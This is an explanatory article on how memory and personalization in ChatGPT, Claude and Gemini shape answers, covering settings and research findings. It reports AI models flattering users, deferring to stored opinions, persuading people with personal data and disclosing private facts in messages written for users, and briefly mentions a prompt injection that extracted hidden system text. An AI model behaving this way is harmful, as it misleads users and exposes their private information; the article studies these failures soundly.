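# User control over personalization and context isolation in commercial AI assistants

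## What an assistant reads besides your question

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are commercial AI assistants. A person types a question, and a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next words, writes the answer. All three assistants now keep information about their users from one conversation to the next, in a store called *memory*. *Personalization* means changing an assistant's answers according to what the user has told it or what it has inferred about them.

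Users have several controls over what an assistant reads besides their question. They can change the memory settings or open a temporary chat (called an incognito chat in Claude), which stays out of the chat history and adds nothing to memory. They can also group work into projects, each with its own files and conversations, and write standing custom instructions about themselves or the answers they want. Most of these controls affect *context isolation*, which means keeping information in one conversation or project from influencing another. How much isolation they provide depends on what the product sends to the model along with the question.

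### A model with no memory of its own

When it answers, a language model can draw on its weights, which are numbers fixed by training and the same for every user, and on its context window, which holds all the text the model can refer to while it writes. Anthropic's developer documentation calls the window a "working memory". Companies measure its maximum size in tokens (words or pieces of words). As of early December 2026, the newest Claude models take up to a million tokens in a chat on a paid plan, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's beginner lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

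The model itself keeps nothing from one answer to the next. OpenAI tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless". According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers who build on Claude send the full conversation history with every request by default. So when someone sends a tenth message, the model receives the first nine again, with all the replies. A developer can even invent the assistant's earlier replies, and Claude will continue from them. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. The model still has to process the earlier text, and OpenAI bills for it each time.

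Memory between conversations works the same way. The product saves a note, and software later puts it into a new context window. In an example from Anthropic's lesson, a user mentions a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes it down. When the user opens a new chat on Thursday, the screen is empty, but the note is in the context window before the first message.

### One question, two context windows

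Suppose someone asks, "Should I leave my job to start a business?" With all personalization off, the model receives only this question and the system prompt, which is the company's own text about what the product is and how the model should behave. It can list the usual considerations, or ask about savings and dependants.

In the right-hand column below, the same person has a year of history with the assistant. The details are invented, but none are unusual.

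| Part of the context window | How it gets there | What it might hold for this user |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company writes it | Rules on tone, safety and tools |
| Custom instructions | The user writes them once | "I'm a founder at heart. Be encouraging." |
| Stored memories | The assistant writes them, unprompted or on request | Plans a meal-kit company; has eight months of savings; dislikes the manager |
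| Passages from old chats | A search finds them | A talk in March about "the thing I was meant to do" |
| Project files | The user uploads them | A revenue forecast |
| Connected apps | The user links an account | An email about a rent increase |
| Current conversation | The user and the assistant write it | The nine words, and whatever follows |

Commercial assistants can read more than the user's question. As of early December 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories (separate items ChatGPT has stored), custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources ChatGPT may use, depending on plan and region. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), an article mainly about the company's coding tool, describes the user's prompt as "only a small part of the context".

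Some of these parts are included with every request. When OpenAI launched custom instructions, it promised that the model would consider them for every response. A developer known as swyx soon got ChatGPT to reveal the text that OpenAI had wrapped around them, and Willison (2023) published it in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*. The text told the model to treat the user's profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests, and to judge silently before each answer how closely the request related to it. In 2023, then, the model received the profile even with unrelated questions, and only the model's judgement kept it out of the reply.

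Other parts are included only when the system selects them. OpenAI says ChatGPT does not search the user's history for every response, but looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer. One engineering reason to be selective is "context rot", described in Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*: the more tokens the window holds, the less accurately a model recalls what is in them. A fact can therefore stay in memory for months without anyone outside the company knowing which answers it was used in. ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word a web search, so the question about leaving a job could bring back pages about meal-kit companies.

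The second window allows a much better answer. The assistant could point out that eight months of savings will run out before the forecast shows a profit. It could equally respond to the request for encouragement and the talk of destiny by telling the user to go ahead.

### Useful tailoring and bent judgement

Much personalization simply improves the answer. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, compares answers to the same questions with and without memory. In one example, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it names the photographer's camera, housing and two flash models, recommends one trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both flashes. The remembered facts determine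 which trigger fits, so the answer should depend on them. The same is true when a vegetarian asks for meal ideas and gets vegetarian recipes.

Memory can also be wrong. OpenAI shows ChatGPT recommending all-night food in Singapore to a traveller who has already gone home. Woodward (2026), a Google vice president, warns in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that a user loves golf, rather than a son who plays it. Users can correct these factual errors once they notice them.

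An accurate memory can also do harm, and this is harder to notice. Suppose a founder asks whether a plan to sell meal kits is sound, and the assistant says it is because its context window contains records of the founder's hopes from the past year. That would be *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The memory is correct that the founder is eager, but that isn't evidence that anyone wants the meal kits.

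In the business example, only some of the profile should affect the assistant's conclusion. The user's savings, rent and dependants are relevant to whether they should resign. Their self-image may reasonably affect the tone of the reply, but it should not change the estimate of the odds. The revenue forecast is a mixed case because it is evidence about the plan, but it was made by someone who wants the plan to succeed. A rough test is whether an adviser with no wish to please the user would need the fact to reach a conclusion. Some parts of the question, such as how often new food companies fail, should get the same answer whoever asks.

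A user stands to lose *epistemic independence*, the ability to form beliefs based on evidence and reasons. It requires that answers to factual and contested questions not bend toward the user's known views, and that any personal influence on them be visible and removable. An assistant can know a good deal about the user and still respect this independence. But an off switch applies to the whole memory store, so it removes useful facts, such as the user's savings, along with hopes that could bias the answer. The user can type the savings back in, but may also reveal the hopes without meaning to. A message that begins "I've finally found the courage to quit" can influence the answer much as a stored memory would, and memory settings don't affect it.

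OpenAI's *Dreaming* sets three goals for good memory: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and constraints, and staying current. It reports gains on all three. None of these results measures whether an answer stays the same when a remembered fact should not affect it.

### From text the user writes to memory the assistant writes

The personal parts of the context window arrived one at a time, over about three years.

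- 20 July 2023: OpenAI released custom instructions as a test for paying users, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023).
- 13 February 2024: OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users, as it announced in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). Free users had it by September.
- 10 April 2025: ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved items, at first on paid plans. A lighter version reached free users from 3 June.
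- 13 August 2025: Gemini began to learn from past chats, a launch that 9to5Google (2025) reported the same day. The setting was on by default, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*.
- 14 January 2026: Google let paying subscribers in the US connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to Gemini, with the connection off by default. Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026) extended the offer to all US users.
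- March 2026: Anthropic brought memory to all Claude users, free and paid, according to a guide from Syracuse University.
- 4 June 2026: OpenAI announced the new version of "dreaming", a background process that builds and updates memories from a user's chats. The technology site Thurrott carried the announcement.
- By late August 2026: Claude was adding to memory during a chat, without waiting for the end. Memory was on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans, with sensitive topics such as health and politics left out unless the user chose otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.
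- 10 November 2026: Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reported that Gemini users in the US were getting a page on which to review, correct and delete what Gemini remembers.

In 2023, an assistant read a profile of the user only if the user had written one. ChatGPT's memory is also on by default, according to an undated Popular Science guide, so all three products now build a profile even if the user does nothing to set one up. The user must still consent before other Google apps are connected or Claude's memory includes sensitive topics.

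### Five questions to ask of any chat

The controls also changed, sometimes while keeping the same name. In February 2024 OpenAI promised that temporary chats "won't use memory". Since late August 2026 ChatGPT has offered both personalized and unpersonalized temporary chats, and the hardware site Notebookcheck found both on a free account in Germany on 29 August. A temporary chat may therefore or may not give the model access to the user's profile. Five separate questions are more informative than the label. The answers below describe the products as of early December 2026 unless another date is given.

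1. Does the chat read memory? Reading means using stored information in the answer, and for this purpose custom instructions and passages from old chats count too. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, an unpersonalized temporary chat uses neither memory nor custom instructions, while a personalized one can use both. The user has to choose before the first message.

2. Does the chat write to memory? Neither kind of temporary chat does so while it stays temporary. If the user saves it, it becomes a regular chat, and with memory on ChatGPT may use it to personalize later answers.

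3. Does the chat stay in the history? Claude lets users switch memory off for a single chat, which then neither reads nor writes memory. But the chat remains in the history, and Claude can still find it when it searches past chats from another conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. What the user wrote there can thus reach a later answer without ever having been in memory. The reverse happens too: in both ChatGPT and Claude, a memory can outlive the deleted chat it came from.

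4. How long does the company retain a copy? A chat can vanish from the user's screen well before it leaves the company's servers. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* gives 30 days as the default for Claude. Google announced a limit of 72 hours for Gemini in August 2025.

5. Does the company use the chat for training or advertising? Training changes the weights of future models, which serve everyone, whereas memory changes the answers of one user. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* treats the two as separate settings, and on the Free, Plus and Pro plans the one for training is on by default. Someone who switches off memory alone therefore still supplies training material. Advertising has its own switches. OpenAI began testing ads in the US on 9 February 2026, and they may appear on the Free and Go plans. If ad personalization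 is on, past chats and memory can help select them, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI maintains that ads do not influence answers, and it shows none in temporary chats.

For the person who wants one answer about the business that isn't influenced by their profile, the first question is the one that matters. The other four are about what happens to the conversation afterwards. Even when the answer to the first question is a clear "no", ChatGPT makes an exception in rare, high-risk situations, when OpenAI may use limited context from earlier conversations for safety, regardless of which settings the user has turned off.

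## How memory changes an assistant's answers

The value of a chat that doesn't read memory depends on how much memory changes the answer. Researchers have measured this since 2025, mostly by asking a model the same question with and without information about a user in its context window. Nearly all of them had to create that information themselves because the companies don't give outside programs access to their assistants' memory. The results therefore apply to the underlying models, with memories that resemble the commercial ones to varying degrees.

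### Thirty-eight students and their chat histories

The study closest to ordinary use, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at 11 US colleges used a chatbot on the researchers' website for questions they would normally ask an AI model. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, about coursework, budgets, recipes, stress and other topics. The researchers then used these histories to test whether a model agrees with the user more when given the history and, separately, whether its explanations move toward the user's outlook.

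To test agreement, the researchers took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only cases where the forum had found the poster at fault, and rewrote them so that any student might have asked. Each model answered under three conditions: without context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile, a short description of the user distilled from those conversations. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies, and its judgments matched the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of a sample.

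| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full conversations (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The ten conflicts came from strangers on Reddit, so the students' histories contained no facts that could excuse the behaviour. The students' gender and political views made no significant difference. Even unrelated, computer-generated conversations of the same length raised agreement by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama. But for three of the five models, the short profile raised agreement far more than the full conversations, which averaged about 34,000 tokens. Jain and colleagues suspect this was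 because the profile came with an instruction to personalize.

The test of outlook covered only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, and used full conversations, not memory profiles. Each model explained one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration, taxes and abortion. The students saw two explanations per topic, one written with their history and one without, and rated how closely each reflected their own views on a four-point scale. On average the history made no significant difference, but it did when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. The students rated the accuracy of that inference themselves. When it was very accurate, they rated the explanation a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when the model could infer nothing.

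Mirroring therefore requires information about the user, while agreement can rise with almost any context. A user who never mentions politics to an assistant gives it less to mirror, but may still get a softer verdict on a quarrel with a flatmate. The sample is a small group of students, and the researchers' memory profile may be cruder than those of commercial products. The result for GPT 5.1 also shows that memory does not always make a model more agreeable.

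### When memory holds an opinion on the question

In everyday use, memory often contains the user's opinion on the question being asked. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer tested this case in *Recalling Too Well*. They generated conversations in which a simulated user voices a misconception, and passed them to Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three memory systems that developers can add to their products. They then asked a model a neutral question on the same subject, giving it only the extracted memories. The test has 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas on which crowd workers had largely agreed. The main measure is how often a model switches to the user's wrong answer on questions it answers correctly with no context.

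On science, GPT-5.2 switched in 1.1% of cases with the full conversation and in 2.6% to 3.7% with the memory systems. On the moral dilemmas, it switched in 5.7% of cases with the full conversation, 18.1% with Zep and 41.2% with Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched on the dilemmas in 1.6% of cases with the full conversation and 40.2% with Mem0. A good result on one test of sycophancy is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another. GPT-5.1's answers stayed stable when the memories were unrelated to the conflict, but GPT-5.2's changed when the memories included an opinion on the exact point.

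Both studies found that a distilled memory usually distorts answers more than the full record does. Bensal and colleagues trace much of this to extraction, the step in which software selects what to store. The full conversation includes the assistant's correction of the user, but the stored snippet often keeps the user's claim and drops the correction. With Mem0, the model later switched its answer on 43.7% of the dilemmas when the assistant had supported the user's misconception and on 42.1% when the assistant had criticized it, compared with 6.9% when the simulated user had conceded the error. When the researchers replaced Mem0's snippets with prose summaries that recorded both speakers, sycophancy on the dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. The distortion therefore depends a good deal on how a company writes its memories, which users mostly can't see.

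Other work has found distortion at the same step. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the long-term stores of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When the agents stored a proposal that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. An assistant can therefore treat its own suggestion as the user's decision months later. Users also do not choose most of what an assistant stores. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT accounts of real users and found that only 4% resulted from an explicit request to remember or forget something. The study identified requests by searching for phrases such as "note that", so it may have missed some.

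The small effect on science questions does not hold for every model. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B on factual questions, with memories that were related to the question but were not evidence for the answer. In one example, the user's school had taught that the Great Wall is visible from space. Across seven memory systems, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 74% to between 56% and 63%, and Qwen's from 49% to between 26% and 36%. By comparison, GPT-5.2 had answered 88% of its science questions correctly without help. A user's beliefs probably influence a model less when it can already answer reliably, which would make memory most risky where the model is least reliable.

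Assistants can pass such errors on to users. In a simulation reported in *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), simulated users who learned facts from a personalized model ended up with less accurate knowledge than those who learned from an ordinary one. A language model played the users, so the result doesn't show how many people would notice the mistakes.

### Facts that turn up in the wrong place

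Taylor (2026), in *Why I Turned Off ChatGPT's Memory*, describes ChatGPT trying to make a basic website feature "as dope as possible" because his custom instructions contained a Kanye West quote. It also gave him advice on barbecue ribs that seemed tailored to his zip code in Hoboken. The rib advice was harmless, and one user's experience doesn't show how often this happens. Several research groups have built benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to find out.

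*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the broadest range of models, 18 in all, on 500 invented cases. Each case has a question and between 4 and 16 memories. In 200 cases, the memories include facts from another part of the user's life that the answer doesn't need. Another 200 pair a neutral question with memories of the user's beliefs or self-image. The last 100 are a control in which a good answer requires the memories. A judging model scored the replies. In the table, "one answer" is the share of cases in which a single reply failed, and "any of three" is the share in which at least one of three replies failed.

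| Model | Irrelevant memory used: one answer / any of three | Sycophancy: one answer / any of three | Useful memory missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | 1.5% / 4% | 36% / 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% / 18% | 76% / 87.5% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24% / 40% | 68.5% / 83.5% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% / 59.5% | 95.5% / 100% | 4% |

Across all 18 models, the median rate at which at least one of three replies failed was 53% for irrelevant memories and almost 98% for sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to select the cases most likely to make models fail, so these figures do not estimate how often real users get bad answers. When only the judging model saw the stored beliefs, it still classified about 30% of answers as sycophantic, so part of the measured sycophancy is ordinary agreeableness or a coincidence of views.

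Most of the sycophancy does come from the memories. When the researchers gave models another user's memories with the same questions, sycophancy failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. GPT-5.2 almost never brought up an irrelevant fact but still deferred to the user's beliefs in over a third of single answers. An assistant that never brings up irrelevant facts may therefore seem to be ignoring the user's profile even while the profile shapes its judgement.

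Extra context can also make answers worse. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with four ways of adding memory. Its 1,700 test items, built around 20 users, check for irrelevant personal details, sycophancy, and near-identical answers to different questions. Models with memory scored 26% to 61% lower overall than the same models without it. The comparison is a little unfair for irrelevant personal details, because a model without memory has none to mention. The drop in resistance to false claims is better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89 out of 100 on this measure without memory and between 56 and 62 with it.

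Hu and colleagues also looked at why this happens. The memory systems returned entries even when the question had nothing to do with the user, and the models gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that humans were 40 to 90 percentage points more accurate than mainstream models at judging whether and how to apply remembered preferences.

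A user's profile can change what a model concludes about someone else. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on a standard test of emotional understanding. One item asks what Kevin most likely feels on hearing of an unexpected promotion. The expected answer is joy, whoever is asking. The study then added profiles of the person asking, each in an advantaged version with money and connections and a disadvantaged version without them. Results changed significantly in 11 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% with no profile, 80% with advantaged profiles and 77% with disadvantaged ones. The test had only 33 questions after disputed items were removed, so each question is worth about three points. The models are also old now, and one, GPT-OSS 20B, improved with a profile. Still, the finding matters for anyone who asks an assistant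 what a colleague or a partner might be feeling.

All of these tests concern what the assistant tells the user, but memory can also leak into what it writes to others on the user's behalf. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) created 10 fictional people with about 147 remembered facts each and had models write messages for them to landlords, employers, doctors and others. The same fact could be necessary for one recipient and inappropriate for another. Failures by GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B included telling a landlord about a suspended nursing licence and giving a human resources office the case number of a divorce.

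GPT-5 inappropriately disclosed 0.1% of the sensitive facts after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks. When the researchers ran each prompt five times, the figure reached 25.1% because the model disclosed different facts on different runs. Over five runs, Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed 44% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 46%. A fact counts as disclosed if it appears even once where it shouldn't, so these percentages do not describe a typical message.

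*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided the CIMemories dataset for its main experiments because many memories make sense only in combination and many labels are missing, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Mireshghallah and colleagues deliberately left facts unlabelled where their three model-simulated privacy attitudes disagreed, which may explain some of the missing labels. Either way, a user can guard against this failure by reading the message before sending it.

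### The GPT-4o update and the delusion cases

OpenAI wrote on 2 May 2025 that memory had in some cases made the effects of sycophancy in ChatGPT worse, but that it had no evidence of memory increasing sycophancy broadly. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, gave no figures. The account concerned an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI had released the update on 25 April and begun to withdraw it three days later. When the account was published, ChatGPT had been drawing on all past conversations for only three weeks, and the experiments with memory profiles came later.

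OpenAI mainly blamed training. Among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Turning memory off would not have protected users from this, or from the sycophancy in the first column of the students' table, where models that knew nothing about the user excused bad behaviour in 30% to 73% of replies.

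Memory also comes up in discussions of people who developed delusions while talking to chatbots. Jain and colleagues cite two cases *The New York Times* reported in 2025. One man talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours and became convinced he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. In the other, ChatGPT told a user that he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed it hard enough.

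Such reporting can document what a chatbot wrote and what the user came to believe, but it can't establish that memory caused either, because no one can rerun the conversation with memory off and reporters hear only about the conversations that went wrong. In a very long conversation, the model also receives earlier messages as input, whatever the memory setting. If accumulated agreement is the problem, turning memory off and continuing in the same chat leaves much of it in place. The user would need a new chat that uses neither memory nor past conversations.

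### From a flattering answer to a changed mind

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people see through sycophantic answers, which would limit the harm. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people read or received advice about a personal conflict from either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. In one experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who got the sycophantic advice became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

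The sycophancy in these experiments came from how the researchers chose to make the model behave, not from memory. Together with the work on memory profiles, the experiments make it plausible that memory leads an assistant to agree more with users, and that this agreement hardens users' positions, but neither body of work tests the full sequence. The ratings are also troubling because, if people prefer advice that flatters them, their satisfaction is no evidence that personalization has helped.

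Trials of personalized persuasion examine a different danger, that a model will use what it knows about people to change their views. Their results seem to conflict. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated social and political topics online with either a human or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human who lacked them. An increase of that size would raise an even chance to about 64%. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over humans.

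*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports trials of 19 models with almost 77,000 people in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Personalization added less than one percentage point to the shift in people's attitudes. Training models to persuade raised their effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims.

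Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team compared. The 81% figure compares a personalized AI with a human, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 has as a debater. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with AI, which isolates the effect of personal information. The studies also used different measures, and a large change in odds can correspond to a modest change in opinion. The estimate by Salvi and colleagues is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 26% to 161%, because its 900 participants were spread over many conditions. Finally, a model that already overwhelms people with facts may gain little from knowing their age.

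The larger trials are better evidence for the effect of personal information itself, and they suggest that a few facts about a person add little to a model's persuasiveness. Neither team gave a model anything like a year of private conversations containing the user's fears, plans and favourite arguments. How persuasive an assistant could be with that material is still unknown.

### What an answer loses without memory

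The same experiments show why many people leave memory on. Bensal and colleagues ran a version of their test in which the simulated user was right and the model, on its own, was wrong. With the user's information available, models switched to the correct answer in about 40% of the science cases and 72% to 87% of the moral ones. Deferring to the user therefore improves a model's answers when the user knows more than the model does. A nurse who has explained a hospital's procedures, or an engineer who has corrected the assistant about a particular machine, has good reason to want the assistant to remember it.

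Attempts to remove only the harmful memories tend to remove useful ones too. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a filter that passes a memory to the model only if it is close enough in meaning to the question. At the strictest setting, the average failure rate fell from 50% to zero for irrelevant memories and from 88% to 14% for sycophancy, but it rose from 20% to 97% on questions that needed memory. When they had a second model choose the memories, fewer useful ones were lost, but sycophancy hardly changed, probably because any filter for relevance tends to keep opinions about the subject of the question.

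Restraint also made assistants less useful in the other tests. In CIMemories, GPT-4o had the lowest rate of inappropriate disclosures, 15%, but its messages contained only 44% of the facts the recipients needed. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to be cautious with memory, its accuracy on tasks that call for personalization fell by 13 to 21 percentage points.

Answers suffer most from a lack of memory when the user wouldn't think to mention an important fact. Someone who asks for a training plan may forget to repeat that they have a heart condition, and someone planning a dinner may forget a guest's allergy. An answer that is sound for most people can then be dangerous for the user or the guest. Taylor prefers to choose the context himself and type it into each prompt, so that he knows what the answer is based on. This works well for people who know which facts are relevant,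 but beginners asking about medicine or tax often don't, so an assistant that remembers can serve them better than a careful prompt.

### Questions better asked without memory

The case for leaving memory out is strongest when the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking, or when the user wants a verdict on themselves. The would-be founder of the meal-kit company could ask about failure rates in a chat without memory and about savings in a chat with it. More generally, the experiments favour an answer without memory for:

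- Factual questions on which the user has already told the assistant what they believe, especially obscure ones. The strongest models rarely gave way on science, but weaker ones often did.
- Judgements of the user's own conduct, plans or work. Three of the five models in the student study excused bad behaviour considerably more often once they had a memory profile, although GPT 5.1 did not.
- Moral dilemmas that the user has discussed before. Here a stored opinion moved even GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a long way.
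- Explanations of contested political issues, if the user's chats reveal their politics. The measured shift is modest, but a reader who sees only one version has no means of noticing it.
- Questions about what other people feel or should do, where the user's background has no bearing on the answer. The evidence for this is thinner and comes from older models.
- Messages to employers, landlords or officials, when memory holds facts that they shouldn't see. The user can paste in the few details that the recipient needs.

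## Choosing what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may remember

Deciding before every question whether the answer should draw on memory takes effort, so most people will probably set memory once for the whole account or never change it. The account settings determine what an assistant stores and what it can read in every ordinary conversation. Memory is on by default in new personal ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accounts. The three assistants differ in what they build memory from, how they treat subjects such as health and politics, and what happens when the user turns memory off. Unless another date is given, the details below describe ChatGPT in October 2026, Claude in November 2026, and Gemini in October and November 2026.

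### ChatGPT: from a list of notes to "dreaming"

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, was a list of notes. The model added notes during conversations, usually when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI concedes that this could feel like talking to someone who wrote down a few things and forgot the rest. The notes also became outdated, and an entry about a July trip could still be there in the autumn.

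In April 2025 OpenAI added what it calls dreaming, a background process that goes through the user's chat history and combines many conversations into one description of the user. It can pick up things the user mentioned but never asked ChatGPT to remember. It can also revise earlier entries, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. For the first year dreaming only supplemented the list, because it did not work well enough alone. A more capable version followed in June 2026, first for Plus and Pro subscribers in the US. OpenAI had cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of the previous amount, and planned to bring the new version to other countries and to the Free and Go plans within weeks.

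This is a large change for someone like the founder with the meal-kit plan. A remark in March about "the thing I was meant to do" would probably never have been saved to the list, because it contains no cue to save anything. Dreaming could combine it with a dozen similar remarks and describe the founder as a born entrepreneur, even if no single message said so.

OpenAI compared three generations of the system offered to paying subscribers: the 2024 list, the 2025 combination of list and dreaming, and the 2026 version of dreaming without the list. One test measures whether answers correctly use a fact about the user that the question requires. Another measures whether answers follow the user's preferences. The last uses questions whose right answer changes over time, and OpenAI reports "a substantial lift" from dreaming on this test.

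Where the option is available, ChatGPT users can return to the older list of memories by choosing "Saved memories" under Settings > Personalization > Memory, or switch to the newer experience by choosing "Try improved memory". The list shows each memory separately, so users can read and delete them one by one. On some plans, they can also search and sort the list and see earlier versions. The newer experience shows a summary, which may leave out things that ChatGPT can still use. The list is better for users who mainly want to know what is stored, though it has more stale entries.

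Choosing the list may not limit ChatGPT to it, because some accounts have two further switches, "Reference saved memories" and "Reference chat history". Leaving the first on and turning the second off comes closest to how ChatGPT's memory worked in 2024. The opposite combination isn't possible, because switching off saved memories also switches off chat history. If the accounts analysed in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* are typical, even a list-only memory will consist mostly of entries ChatGPT added on its own.

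### What "off" leaves behind in ChatGPT

Turning off Memory does not delete any chats. If the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from whatever is still in the chat history, according to OpenAI. That apparently includes conversations held while Memory was off.

A stronger command, "Delete and turn off memory", also erases the remembered information shown in the summary. It still leaves the chats in place, so ChatGPT can use them to build a new profile. When a user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI keeps the saved memories but schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days. To start again with an empty memory, a user has to remove the old chats, and any files or connected apps that contain the same facts, before turning memory back on.

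ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" button for single topics, which reduces later references to the information but leaves its source in place. OpenAI promises fewer mentions, which a user could easily mistake for less influence. GPT-5.2's results in PersistBench suggest that a model that rarely mentions the user's profile may still defer to it. For a topic that might bias the assistant's judgement, deleting the memory and its source is safer than using the button.

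ChatGPT has no separate switch for sensitive subjects. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can remember sensitive information that users share, and advises them to review their settings or use an unpersonalized temporary chat for such conversations. Users therefore have to recognize a sensitive conversation before it begins.

Parents or guardians can manage the supported ChatGPT memory settings on a linked teenager's account through parental controls, and owners and administrators can manage them in a company workspace. Improved memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated data. It is not covered by the patient-data contract that US health privacy law requires OpenAI to have with these customers, and OpenAI tells their staff not to enter patient information while using it.

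### Claude: entries by topic, with sensitive subjects left out

Claude's memory used to be a single summary that software produced from the user's chats every 24 hours, and a small number of organizations still have this version. For everyone else, Claude now writes separate entries by topic during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude already has the new date in the next conversation. Claude saves some things unprompted and others because the user says "remember this". The settings page lists every topic, and the user can open, correct or delete each one.

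Claude's newer memory covers more subjects as well as using a different method. Anthropic describes the older memory as focused on work: the user's role, projects, technical preferences and communication style. The newer one also covers "the people and places in your work and life". That makes Claude more useful for planning a family visit, but more of what it stores could also be relevant to the personal questions where memory raised agreement most in the student study.

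Memory is on by default on the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans. For Team and Enterprise customers, the default depends on when the organization was created. In most organizations created on or after 31 October 2026, memory is on by default for each member unless they had already turned it off with the same account. In older organizations, it stays off until the member turns it on. Memory is not on by default for organizations under US health privacy rules, government platforms or Claude for Teachers.

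An organization's owner can switch Claude's memory off for everyone but cannot switch it on for an individual. Switching it off does not delete the entries Claude has already stored, and Claude can use them again if the owner switches memory back on. Members cannot see or delete these entries while memory is off, so anyone who wants one removed has to delete it beforehand.

Claude treats sensitive subjects more cautiously than ChatGPT and Gemini do. By default, it does not store information about topics such as health, race, ethnicity, religious belief, politics or gender identity. The first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user include these topics. The user can also include them in the settings. Claude then saves such information from that point on, without going back over earlier chats, and shows a notice each time. Old versions of the mobile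 app can't show this notice, so Claude does not save sensitive information there. If the user later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has stored.

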